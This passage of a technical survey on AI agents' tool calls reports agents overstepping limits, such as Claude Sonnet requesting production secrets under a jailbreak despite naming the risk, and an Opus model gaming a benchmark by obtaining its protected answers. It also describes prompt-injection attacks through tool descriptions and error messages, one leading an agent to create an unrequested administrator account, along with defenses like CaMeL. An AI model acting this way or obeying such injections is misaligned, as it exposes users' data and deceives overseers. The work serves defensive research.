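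Like Sun and colleagues with When2Tool, the researchers trained probes on the models' hidden states. One probe predicted whether a model needed the tool, and another predicted whether the model would call it. In most of the wrong decisions, the first probe had correctly identified the need, but the model didn't act accordingly. The two probes also relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the hidden states just before the model began to write. When software forced Qwen3-8B to act on the first probe's prediction, wrong decisions fell from 41.6 to 9.4 percent on arithmetic and from 30.5 to 19.9 percent on factual questions.

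As with When2Tool, the probe may partly detect what hard problems look like, so this result doesn't show that the model represents its own need for a tool. The probe worked better on arithmetic than on factual questions, where difficulty is harder to see.

In a further test, Cheng and colleagues asked each model whether it needed a tool to answer a question, yes or no, and then told it to answer. This is the closest their study comes to requiring a reason. The table gives the results for arithmetic. Its first column of figures shows how well the stated need predicted the measured need, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

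| Model | Stated need against measured need | Action contradicted the stated need | Asking changed whether the model called the tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 5.4% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | 19.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 3.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 2.1% | 49.3% |

When asked whether it needed the calculator, Qwen3-8B acted on its answer 98 percent of the time, so someone reading its logs would find almost no mismatches. But its answers were a poor indicator of whether it needed the calculator, and asking the question changed its decision on nearly half of the problems. On the factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B always answered "no" and never searched, although it needed to search for 28 percent of them. Its answers matched its behavior every time but gave no indication of when it needed the tool.

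The researchers suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with an answer once it is in the model's context. If so, the stated need helps cause the call, but we can't tell from it how the model would have decided without being asked. A full sentence might be more informative than a yes or no, but this experiment didn't test that.

#### The prompt's push towards calling

Parts of the prompt that a stated reason is unlikely to mention can also cause a tool call. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. They kept the pairs in which one verb, such as "write", led to a tool call and the other, such as "discuss", led to a text reply. They then averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two requests in each pair to get a single direction.

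On 200 new pairs, adding this direction to the model's activity produced a call for every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped the call for every "write" request. After the researchers adjusted its strength, the same direction switched web searches on and off in all 100 pairs of search requests. It had less effect in long customer-service conversations, where subtracting it stopped 36.7 percent of calls and adding it turned 70.0 percent of text replies into calls. The researchers found similar directions in six other models.

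They also removed parts of the prompt to see what made the model call tools. The full prompt had a description of the model's role, a description of the tool and a template for writing a call. The table gives the average probability that the model would begin its response with a call.

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to analyze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role, tool description and template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
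| Role and tool description | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Role and template | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Template only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The model made almost no calls without the template, which isn't surprising because it had no instructions for writing one. The last row is better evidence that the template encourages calls, since the template alone led to a call even when the user had asked for an analysis and the prompt described no tool. The request still mattered, as the model made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

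A model might explain such a call by writing "I need to run this code", and a reader would have no reason to suspect the template. Gong and colleagues found a cause that a stated reason could easily leave out, but they didn't test whether any stated reason did. They switched off the model's thinking mode and looked only at how its response began. The direction also controls only whether the model makes a call, so it doesn't explain which tool or query the model chooses.

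#### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Reasoning models write much more before they act, but what they write doesn't reliably mention what influenced them either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a preference that could affect their answers. The cues came from the user or in a tool's result, and were either explicit or implied.

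All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge the cue in their reasoning when it came from a tool, and more likely to follow it without acknowledging it. Implied cues had a similar effect in nearly every comparison. Two changes to the prompt didn't reliably close either gap. These gaps matter for search agents because much of what influences them comes from tool results.

Two automated judges decided what counted as acknowledging a cue. They used the same rubric, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. The tasks may also have required so little reasoning that the models could have reached their answers without writing it out. Models might disclose a cue more often on tasks where they have to work out how to apply it.

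One way to test whether a stated reason affects a tool call is to change the reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's written reasoning and checks whether the rest of the response follows them. It finds that the effect depends on the difficulty of the task. In the footbridge example, a developer could replace "Tom Reed" with "Ana Petrov" in the thought and let the model write the query again. If the query changed, the thought had influenced it, but the developer still wouldn't know why the model wrote "Reed". To find out, the developer could change the newspaper's snippet. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses experiments of this kind to evaluate models' explanations of their behavior. It finds reasoning that left out important parts of a decision even when the researchers had planted no cue.

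### Whether the evidence supports the call

A reader can find the mistake in the Reed search by looking at two snippets. In a longer run, the reader needs a list of what the agent had to establish before it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives such lists for SafeActBench, a benchmark of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. The benchmark focuses on *consequential actions*, which change something outside the model.

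In one example, a customer asks for a refund of a duplicate charge, C2. The agent has to establish that C2 really is a duplicate, that it qualifies for a refund and that the amount is right. Looking up another charge, C1, doesn't count, even if the amounts are the same. An agent could skip these checks, refund C2 and turn out to be right, so the final result wouldn't reveal the problem. If *R*(*a*) is the set of facts required for an action *a*, then:

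*a* is supported ⟺ every fact in *R*(*a*) was established before *a*

A program checks this using the task, the tool results and the order of the calls. It doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so a developer can run the same kind of check on an agent that gives no reasons.

The test covered five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two agent systems. In the 131 cases that called for one action, the agents that attempted an action did so too early 37.0 to 66.9 percent of the time. Once they had all the evidence, agents acted correctly at least 93.2 percent of the time in nine of the ten model-system combinations and 83.3 percent of the time in the other. In the 175 cases where the right decision was to investigate and then do nothing, the agents stopped before finishing the investigation 21.7 to 62.9 percent of the time.

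The agents did much better when they only had to judge an action that someone else had proposed. For three of the combinations, the researchers tested both judging and acting on the same cases. The agents judged the proposed action correctly at least 95 percent of the time, but completed at most 52 percent of the cases when they had to investigate and act themselves. An agent's ability to judge a proposed action is therefore weak evidence that it will check the facts before acting.

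Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases. This made agents act much less often, but they still did so in about half of the cases. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the missing record. The record was also missing in two further versions. In one, the agent received the relevant tool responses in a single package. In the other, the requester claimed to have checked the record and found it satisfactory. The table gives the number of cases out of 43 in which each agent acted.

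| Model | Record missing | Responses in one package | Requester vouched for the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 23 | 18 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 23 | 13 | 6 |

The requester's claim made the agents more cautious, perhaps because it drew attention to the missing record. The effect of the package was statistically clear only for Qwen. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect on any of the three.

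The early-action rates depend on how strict the researchers' lists of required facts are, and the agents never saw those lists. The benchmark also can't show what an agent relied on. If an agent retrieved the right record, ignored it and issued the refund for another reason, the refund would still count as supported.

### Whether the call is permitted

An agent can have good evidence for a call that its rules forbid. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in words also refuse it in their tool calls. The benchmark had 17,420 runs, in which six models worked with simulated tools in fields such as pharmaceuticals, finance and law. Most of the requests were for data that the agent wasn't allowed to access, and many used a *jailbreak*, text meant to get a model to break its rules.

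One version of the prompt told the models to check that each call was authorized and to explain any refusal. Even then, in 219 runs, about 5 percent of the harmful requests, a model refused in its final reply after making a forbidden call. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

These refusals came after the calls, so they aren't reasons for making the calls. A model may have looked up the data, recognized that it was sensitive and declined to share it. The lookup was still forbidden, but the refusal didn't necessarily contradict the model's earlier reasoning.

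The researchers also examined what models wrote before acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made forbidden calls in 254 of the runs they analyzed, and in 222 of these it first identified the risk in its reasoning. In one example, Claude recognized a jailbreak and listed reasons not to bypass security, but decided to use the tools anyway and "let the access controls handle" whether the user had permission. It requested four production secrets, including a database password, and the software blocked the requests. Claude's stated reason was consistent with the call and may have been faithful, but the call was still forbidden.

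The count of 222 is approximate because it comes from a keyword search whose error rate nobody measured. The same search assigned this category to 99 percent of the forbidden calls in legal tasks, possibly because words such as "privilege" are common in legal requests. Claude made the fewest forbidden calls of the six models, though largely because it often used no tools.

A written warning is therefore worth a reviewer's attention, but software has to check permission against the call itself. A search for warnings would also miss many forbidden calls, since the same keyword search found no refusal or mention of risk with 39 percent of DeepSeek V3.2's forbidden calls.

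### Why developers might still keep the reasons

A reason can help with debugging even if it isn't faithful. Without the thought in the footbridge example, the log would show only a search for someone named Tom Reed, and the developer might suspect the search tool or a faulty filter. The thought suggests that the model misread a page, so the developer can check the newspaper's snippet first. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, the developer will have lost a few minutes.

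Some failures can be identified only when the agent states its reasons. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) sorts agent failures into types, including overlooking relevant information, using misleading information and choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. A reader could not detect that contradiction in a log that contains only calls and results.

Software can also catch obvious mismatches before a call runs. It could hold a call if the reason names one person and the query names another, or ask the model to try again if the model announces a call but doesn't make one. The second check would have flagged the Llama models that stopped calling tools when Sun and colleagues asked them to reason first. Neither check would have flagged the Reed search, where the reason and the query agree.

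For mistakes like that one, the developer could require each reason to quote the result it relies on. The quotation would make the evidence easier to check, because the reader would see "the café beside the footbridge, designed by Tom Reed" right next to the claim that Reed designed the footbridge. It wouldn't prove that the model had used the passage, and none of these studies tested the idea.

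## Preventing misuse when programs can call tools

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete every contact whose last email dates from before 2024. The agent writes this program, and the user approves it:

```python
for c in get_contacts():
    if c["last_email"] < "2024-01-01":
        delete_contact(c["id"])
```

Contacts the user has never emailed have an empty `last_email` field. Python sorts empty text before any date, so the program also deletes someone the user added yesterday. With direct calls, the model would have read the contact list before deleting anyone, and it might have noticed the empty fields. Here, neither the model nor the user saw any of the contacts, and one approval covered every deletion in the loop.

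The model also uses error messages and printed search results to write its next program, so anyone who can put text into an error message or a web page can try to influence that program and every tool call it makes. Such text is called *prompt injection* when the model mistakes it for instructions.

### Direct calls and code on ten servers

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler and colleagues measured what agents gain by writing programs and examined the attacks this makes possible. They compared an agent that called tools directly with one that wrote programs, using GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The 34 tasks came from MCP-Bench, a benchmark built on real tool servers. Twenty tasks needed one of the ten servers, ten needed two and four needed three.

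With every model, the agent that wrote code used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than the agent that called tools directly. It finished most tasks by running one program, while the other agent often took dozens of turns. The token savings grew with the number of servers. The researchers call the savings substantial but don't give a percentage. Some of the savings probably came from loading tool descriptions on demand, which only the code-writing agent did. Searching for tools made a few of its runs unusually slow.

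Three GPT-4o judges scored how well each agent completed its tasks, chose tools and filled in the inputs. The agent that wrote code and the agent that called tools directly scored about the same on most tasks. The code-writing agent did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because its program left out a branch the task needed. An agent making direct calls could notice the problem and recover. Direct calls also sometimes did better on open-ended reading tasks with Wikipedia and Reddit, while code suited the math and unit conversion servers.

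### Attacks on agents that write code

Felendler and colleagues list sixteen classes of attack and sort them by the phase in which each takes effect.

| Phase | Classes | What the attacks do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding tools | 2 | Use misleading file or tool names to influence the plan |
| Writing the program | 2 | Use hostile text or error messages to get harmful code |
| Running the program | 3 | Turn a tool's output into part of a command |
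| Returning results | 3 | Supply false values, misleading formats or altered permissions |
| Effects on the system | 6 | Send out data, read other files, use up resources or try to leave the sandbox, among others |

The last phase covers the damage a harmful program can do once it runs. The researchers tested four attacks, one from each of the other phases, on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They built a server for a database of users and the doors each could open, and assumed an attacker controlled part of it.

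| Source of the hostile content | Result | Also worked with direct calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A file description | The agent reversed a query and returned the wrong people | Yes |
| A tool description | The agent kept rewriting a program that could never work | Yes |
| A tool's result | The agent listed the doors that a different person could open | No |
| An error message | The agent created an administrator account that nobody had requested | No |

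The harmful programs in these attacks used only tools the agent was allowed to call, so none of them had to break out of the sandbox. In the first case, the agent also reported that it had completed the task.

The "No" entries are less convincing. An agent making direct calls could also receive the wrong person's record and pass it to the next tool, and it can follow instructions in a tool's result. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested undefended agents that made direct calls, and hidden instructions succeeded in 2,322 of 13,935 runs. Code probably makes these attacks easier to miss, because the value passes between tools without entering the model's context.

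Felendler and colleagues propose defenses for each stage of running a program. Before the program runs, software scans it for dangerous operations, and a separate model checks file and tool descriptions for hidden instructions. The program then runs in a container with limits on time and memory. Afterward, a model compares the result with the user's request and blocks error messages that contain instructions.

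Together, these defenses stopped all four attacks in every trial. This is surprising for the third attack, because another person's record looks like a valid answer. But the researchers didn't test attackers who adapted to the defenses, and a model that judges text can be persuaded by that text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses.

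### Writing the program before reading anything

Some defenses limit what hostile text can affect instead of trying to recognize it. One such defense, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), uses code-as-plan as a security measure. One model writes the program from the user's request alone and never sees untrusted text. A second model reads that text and answers questions about it, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and applies rules about where data may go.

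Suppose the user wants to know who designed the Harrow Street footbridge and asks the agent to email the name to Maria. In simplified form, the first model might write:

```python
pages = web_search("Harrow Street footbridge designer")["results"]
name = ask_reader("Who designed the footbridge?", pages)
send_email(to="maria@example.com", body=f"The designer is {name}.")
```

One of the pages contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail to a stranger. An ordinary agent would read this along with everything else and might follow it. In CaMeL, only the second model reads it, through `ask_reader`, and that model has no email tool. It could still give a false answer, so Maria might receive the wrong name or some other text from the page. But the page can't add a call or change the recipient, because the first model set the calls and the recipient before the search ran.

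The rules matter when an input comes from untrusted text. If the user had asked the agent to email the designer, the program would have to take the address from a web page, and a hostile page could supply a different one. The interpreter records that the address came from the web, so a rule can make it stop or ask the user. The rule also interrupts the request when the address is genuine.

The earlier footbridge program mistakenly picked out the designer of a café. CaMeL would probably have avoided this mistake because it has a model read the snippets. But CaMeL does not let the model that chooses the calls read results before writing the next program, because they could contain hostile text.

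A badly written program can also weaken the separation. Dongol points out that a corrupted answer can depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If the program gave the second model both private mail and a hostile page, then sent the answer to the page's owner, the answer could contain the mail.

### What the protection costs

Xu and colleagues tested CaMeL and three other defenses on 15 open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and ran the tasks with and without hostile instructions planted in the tool results. In the other three defenses, the agent's own model writes the restrictions that software then enforces. The model writes a policy on permitted calls in Progent, a graph of planned calls in IPIGuard, and an expected sequence of calls and a list of checks on their inputs in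 DRIFT.

| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0 | 17,100 |

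CaMeL stopped more than 99 percent of the attacks that succeeded without a defense. Of the 20 attacks that got through, 17 involved a single model with 2.6 billion parameters. But with CaMeL, the agents completed fewer than half as many tasks and used more than three times as many tokens as they did without a defense.

Much of that loss came from programs that wouldn't run. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15 percent of runs ended without a working program, even after up to ten attempts at repair. The share was 68 percent with Granite-4.2-8B, because the model returned no code at all. In the Gemma 4 family, it fell from 22.9 percent for the smallest model to 3.3 percent for the largest. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking and limited each response to 2,048 tokens. A large current model would probably lose much less with CaMeL than these figures suggest.

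Among the other three defenses, a mistake in a program usually made the task fail, but a mistake in a policy could let an attack through. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0 percent with the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2 percent with the largest, as larger models followed the hostile instructions more often.

#### Reading freely, writing only as planned

Xu and colleagues designed CapLite. As in CaMeL, a model plans from the user's request before it reads anything else, but the plan fixes only the calls that change something, so the agent can choose its lookups as it goes. Before each planned change, ordinary software checks that every recipient, amount or other important value appears exactly in the request. If a value appears only in a tool's result, the software asks the user.

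No attack succeeded, but the agents' task completion rate under attack was 21 percentage points lower than that of undefended agents. CapLite's plans also can't loop over records or branch on what the agent finds. CaMeL outperformed CapLite by 12.2 and 13.5 points on two Gemma models that reliably wrote working programs.

The count of zero also excludes attacks on the answer itself. AgentDojo has 20 cases for each model in which the attacker only wants a particular sentence in the final reply, and CapLite doesn't defend against these attacks. This is a serious gap for a search agent, because an attacker can make it give a false answer without making it call a tool.

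#### Withdrawing tools and approving exact calls

Dongol used computer-checked proofs to study agents that follow a fixed plan but whose model may obey any instruction it reads. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the same agent with a model that ignores injected instructions.

One theorem shows that an agent is secure if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers only one call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. If the tools are withdrawn later, an injection in a hostile email can call them first. An agent that only summarizes web pages could work under this rule, but the footbridge agent couldn't, because it has to send an email after the search.

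For tasks like that, the alternative is to ask the user for approval, and the protection depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves one use of the email tool, an injected instruction can use up that approval to send private data, and the software then blocks her real message. If she approves the exact recipient and text, an injected call gets through only if it is identical. Even then, an attacker who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the approved text.

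The proofs don't cover a search engine that the attacker runs, because the attacker would see the query before choosing a reply. A query can contain private data, so running a search can leak it.

Other researchers apply similar limits to the program's code. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes Scala, and before the program runs, a compiler checks which powers it uses. The design assumes that the model may act entirely in the attacker's interest.

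### Reviewing the calls inside a script

Claude Code added its own version of code actions, called Code Mode, in November 2026, according to InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (2026). Claude writes JavaScript that reads files, edits them and runs commands, and Claude Code runs the script in the user's session. The feature is off by default.

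Claude Code has several permission modes for deciding whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in Manual mode it asks the user before most edits, commands and network access. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead. Code Mode runs in the terminal, where recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode by default.

With Code Mode on, the classifier reviews the code rather than each tool call, according to Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*. The code may not determine what the calls will do. In Anthropic's example, the program searches for a function and changes a setting in the first file that contains it, so the code doesn't name the file, which depends on the search results.

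Reviewing the whole program also helps, because a reviewer who sees one deletion at a time may approve each of them, while the code makes it obvious that the agent is about to delete something for every record in a list. The best check would use both the code and the actual inputs.

Users can add their own checks to Claude Code through *hooks*, scripts that run at set points, such as before a tool call. In Code Mode, if such a hook fails to run or takes too long, Claude Code may refuse the call, which is safer than allowing it unchecked. Programs normally stop after ten minutes, and the settings in a downloaded project can't turn Code Mode on. The conversation shows the tool calls, including changes to files, but the user has to open a separate view to read the code.

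A person asked to approve forty tool calls in a row is unlikely to check each one carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts and warns that people stop paying close attention. The figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of those requests may have deserved approval.

#### Why OpenAI keeps approvals outside the program

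OpenAI lets developers require approval for tools on MCP servers, and a program that calls one of these tools pauses until someone approves the call. OpenAI still recommends direct calls for actions that need approval, because direct calls make clear what someone has authorized. It also tells developers to require approval in their own application before high-impact actions, whichever way the model makes the call.

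When a program pauses for approval inside a loop, the user sees one deletion but not how many will follow. The contacts task could avoid this by separating the search from the deletion. A program would find the matching contacts and return their names and dates. The model would read them and make one direct call with the full list, which the user could approve or correct. The model or the user might then notice the contacts without a date. The deletion tool would need to accept a list, and the approval should cover that exact list.

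### When every call is allowed

Agents sometimes use permitted tools for a purpose nobody intended. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how the model, while being tested on a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, recognized the test and obtained the protected answers. The Decoder reports two such cases. In one, the model confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search before submitting it, and in the other it submitted the answer directly. Anthropic says this is the first documented case of a model identifying and solving a benchmark this way without knowing beforehand which one it was taking.

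The unintended solutions had little effect on the score. In the multi-agent version of the test, an improved check flagged them on 11 questions. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right, so the score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Benchmark answers also leak onto public websites, so some of the 11 may be answers the agents happened to come across.

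Anthropic had given the agents web search, page fetching and code execution for this test. Checking permissions on each call might not have revealed the problem, which was what the calls achieved together. The token limit didn't prevent it. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing the runs afterward, and blocking particular sources then removed the route.

Unintended actions have also affected outside systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes an example of Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.

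### Controls in order

A developer can limit which tools a program can reach, check each call before it runs, check the calls in a task as a whole, and review the record afterward. The earlier controls matter more because they remove options that the later ones would otherwise have to guard against.

#### Narrow wrappers

A wrapper should let a program do only what the task needs. If an agent only ever sends answers to the person who asked, it doesn't need `send_email(to, body)`. This wrapper removes the choice of recipient:

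```python
def email_answer(body: str) -> None:
    """Email the answer to the user who made this request."""
```

The software fills in the address, so a hostile page can't change it. For the contacts task, a wrapper could archive contacts for thirty days instead of deleting them. The program would still choose the wrong contacts, but the user could restore them.

OpenAI also advises making calls *idempotent* where possible, so that running one twice has the same effect as running it once. If a program crashes after sending 22 of 40 invoices, the model may run it again from the start. A wrapper that checks invoice numbers against a record of those sent would skip the first 22.

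#### Permissions for each call

Some tools have to accept a recipient, a file or an amount. The developer's software should then check each call outside the sandbox, where the program can't alter the rules. This function handles requests from a program to send email:

```python
def handle_send_email(task, program_id, to, body):
    log(program_id, "send_email", to, body)
    if to not in task.allowed_recipients:
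        raise ToolError("This recipient needs the user's approval.")
    if task.emails_sent >= 3:
        raise ToolError("This task has reached its limit of 3 emails.")
    task.emails_sent += 1
    deliver(to, body)
```

The allowed recipients come from the user's request or settings. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes the same principle for coding agents. The software treats every tool call as an untrusted request and checks it against permissions stored outside the conversation. The model can't change those permissions by giving a convincing reason or a warning, since models sometimes name a risk in their reasoning and proceed anyway. The function's error messages are fixed sentences, so outsiders can't use them to insert instructions that the model would read before writing its next program.

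*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) separates tools that read from tools that change something. The first kind can bring in hostile instructions, and those instructions target the second kind. A tool that fetches web pages belongs in both groups, because the address it requests can carry private data to whoever runs the site. When Xu and colleagues planted instructions to fetch an attacker's address, undefended agents followed them in 85 of 168 runs. CapLite blocked all of these fetches by checking addresses as strictly as it checks recipients.

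#### Limits on calls and spending

A permission check treats the first payment and the fiftieth alike, so a loop also needs a limit on the total. If a task may make at most *n* payments of at most *m* dollars each, and may spend at most *B* dollars in total, then:

largest possible loss = min(*n* × *m*, *B*)

If a task is limited to three payments of up to $50 each and a total budget of $100, a faulty or hijacked program could lose up to $100. Without limits, the loss would depend on how many times the loop ran. The software has to keep the count for the whole task, as `handle_send_email` does, because a counter inside the program would restart with each new program.

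Limits don't prevent the first bad payment. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) considers a bill that tells an agent to also pay the attacker, and a list of approved payees that would block that payment. A low limit on calls also can't protect the contacts task, because that task may legitimately require hundreds of deletions. Its limit could instead come from the list the user approved.

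Retries need a limit too. In one attack that Felendler and colleagues tested, every program failed and the agent kept writing new ones. Stopping that cycle requires a cap on the number of programs, or on the tokens and time for the whole task, because a cap on calls within each program doesn't limit how many programs the agent writes.

#### Logs of each inner call

A log that contains only the program and its final output would omit most of what happened in the contacts task. When a program calls functions in the developer's application, OpenAI records each call as a separate item with a field that identifies the program, so a developer can trace forty deletions to the loop that produced them. The function above writes to the log before it checks permission, so the log includes refused calls, which may be the first sign of an injected instruction.

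The log should also include the results of the tool calls. In the contacts task, the code looks reasonable and every deletion has a valid ID, but only the records returned by `get_contacts` would show that some of the dates were empty.

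## Testing an interface before relying on it

Published results depend so much on the model and the wrappers that a developer can't use them to determine which interface suits a particular agent. The developer has to compare the interfaces with the model, tools and tasks the agent will use.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test is to run the same tasks with direct tool calls, with code, and with code plus a required reason. If the reason goes in a record that holds both thoughts and code, adding it also changes the output format. Running an extra version with the record but no reason separates the effect of the reason from the effect of the format. Hugging Face's comparison did not include this version.

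| Version | What the model writes | Change from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct calls | Tool requests, several per turn if the model can | |
| Code | A program in plain text | How the model calls tools |
| Code in a record | `{"code": "..."}` | The format |
| Record with a reason | `{"thoughts": "...", "code": "..."}` | The required reason |

If the record with a reason beats plain code by four points and the record without one beats it by three, most of the gain comes from the format. For a stricter check, a developer can add a version that puts the reason after the code. The model then writes about as much text, but the reason comes too late to affect that program.

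Everything else should stay the same, including the model version, its hidden reasoning setting and the tools. The direct-call version should get the same information about return values as the wrappers. A cap of ten turns restricts an agent that makes one call per turn much more than one that writes loops, so a cap on tokens, money or time is fairer. If the agent searches the live web, the developer can save the pages or alternate between versions, so that every version searches roughly the same web.

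Yang and colleagues took useful precautions in their comparison of coding agents. They gave each run a fresh configuration folder and discarded its changes before the next run. They deleted the project's version history, where an agent could have found the actual fix, and added the grading tests only after the agent had stopped. For the computation tasks, the software would not start if it found an answer key in the agent's folder. It also regularly checked that the grader gave full marks to a known correct answer.

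Vendors discount recently processed text, apparently with no documented way to turn the discount off, so an agent can look cheaper just because a similar run came before it. Running the versions in random order helps, as does calculating the cost a second time with every token at full price.

### Choosing the tasks

Most test tasks should come from the agent's real work, including some where it has to read a result before it can continue. Some tasks should need no tool, because otherwise the test can't show whether the agent calls tools when it doesn't need them.

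Sun and colleagues tested whether a task needed tools by making the model answer without them and checking whether it was right. The result applies only to that model, and a lucky guess can make a task seem not to need a tool, so a developer should try each task several times. Tasks meant to require a tool should use invented facts or facts from private records, so that the model can't answer from memory.

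The test should also include requests that none of the available tools can handle. Yin and colleagues wrote each request so that only one tool could answer it, then withheld that tool. A developer can do the same with tasks the agent normally solves, giving it no tools in one run and only irrelevant ones in another. The agent passes if it says it can't do the task. Developers should score these runs separately, because an agent that refused everything would pass them all.

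It is risky to choose tasks by whether one version has already solved them, as the *ProgAgent* researchers did with their database tasks.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task success | Tasks that end with the right answer or the right data | The scorer may be wrong |
| Correct calls | Required calls that reach the tool with the right inputs | A different set of calls may work equally well |
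| Needed calls missed | Tasks that need a tool but where a required call never runs | Looking only at answers hides these |
| Needless calls | Calls on tasks the model can do alone | An agent that has stopped using tools scores perfectly |
| Invented tools | Impossible requests where the agent uses a nonexistent or irrelevant tool, or makes up a result | A made-up result may leave no trace in the call log |
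| Agreement between reason and call | Reasons followed by the call they announce | The reason and the call can both be wrong |
| Cost per solved task | Cost of all runs, divided by the number of tasks solved | Counting only successful runs hides the cost of failures |

The call counts have to include calls made inside programs, or they will greatly understate tool use in code. To measure agreement between what the model said and what it did, Cheng and colleagues counted cases where it said it needed a tool but made no call, and cases where it made a call after saying it needed none. Reporting these separately is useful because the first suggests trouble producing calls and the second a habit of calling tools.

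Cost comparisons should include failed runs. Suppose direct calls cost 10 cents per run and solve 80 of 100 tasks, while code costs 8 cents per run and solves 50. Code is cheaper per run, but it costs 16 cents per solved task, compared with 12.5 cents for direct calls. Yang and colleagues cite research in which failed coding runs used about ten times as much computing as successful ones, so leaving failures out can badly distort a comparison.

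### How many tasks it takes

Suppose direct calls solve 80 percent of tasks and code solves 85. A test has 80 percent *power* if it would detect a real difference of this size 80 percent of the time. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and separate sets of tasks for the two interfaces, each needs:

*n* = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 903 tasks

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. The part in parentheses measures how much chance affects the two scores, and 0.05 is the difference between those scores. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

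#### Using the same tasks for both

Running both interfaces on the same tasks removes much of the noise, since a hard task is usually hard for both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for this *paired* design. It subtracts a term from the part in parentheses, where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of results:

2 × *r* × √(0.80 × 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.15)

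The test needs about 455 tasks if the correlation is 0.5 and about 275 if it is 0.7. Only tasks on which the interfaces get different results help show which interface is better. At a correlation of 0.5, these are about 15 percent of the tasks in this test, with code ahead on 10 percent and behind on 5.

Some sample-size calculators make it easy to get half the number of tasks needed. In Kotawala's example, distinguishing 60 from 65 percent with a correlation of 0.3 takes 1,028 tasks. But if you take the figure that one of three common tools gives for separate sets of tasks and multiply it by 0.7, you get only 515.

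Many developers will have far fewer tasks than this. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates that a paired test with 60 tasks would detect a true 5-point gain only about 8 percent of the time. Even if the change fixed some tasks and never broke any, which is the best case, reaching 80 percent power would take 157 tasks. A 60-task test is still worth running because it would almost certainly reveal a 25-point drop like the one that broken line breaks caused for some OpenAI models.

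#### Tasks built from templates

Tasks that share a template count for less than independent ones, so the test needs more of them. If each template produces *m* tasks, the number needed rises by this factor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*

Here *c* is the correlation, among tasks from the same template, of the differences between the two interfaces. If *c* is 0.2 and each template produces five tasks, the factor is 1.8, so the test needs about 820 tasks, from 164 templates, instead of 455.

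More tasks per template can't make up for too few templates. With 21 templates, as in Rai's test, and the same assumed correlation, an unlimited number of tasks would give no more information than 105 independent ones. That is too few to distinguish 80 from 85 percent in either paired example above. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions made the margin of error on one reading benchmark about three times as large.

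#### Repeating each task

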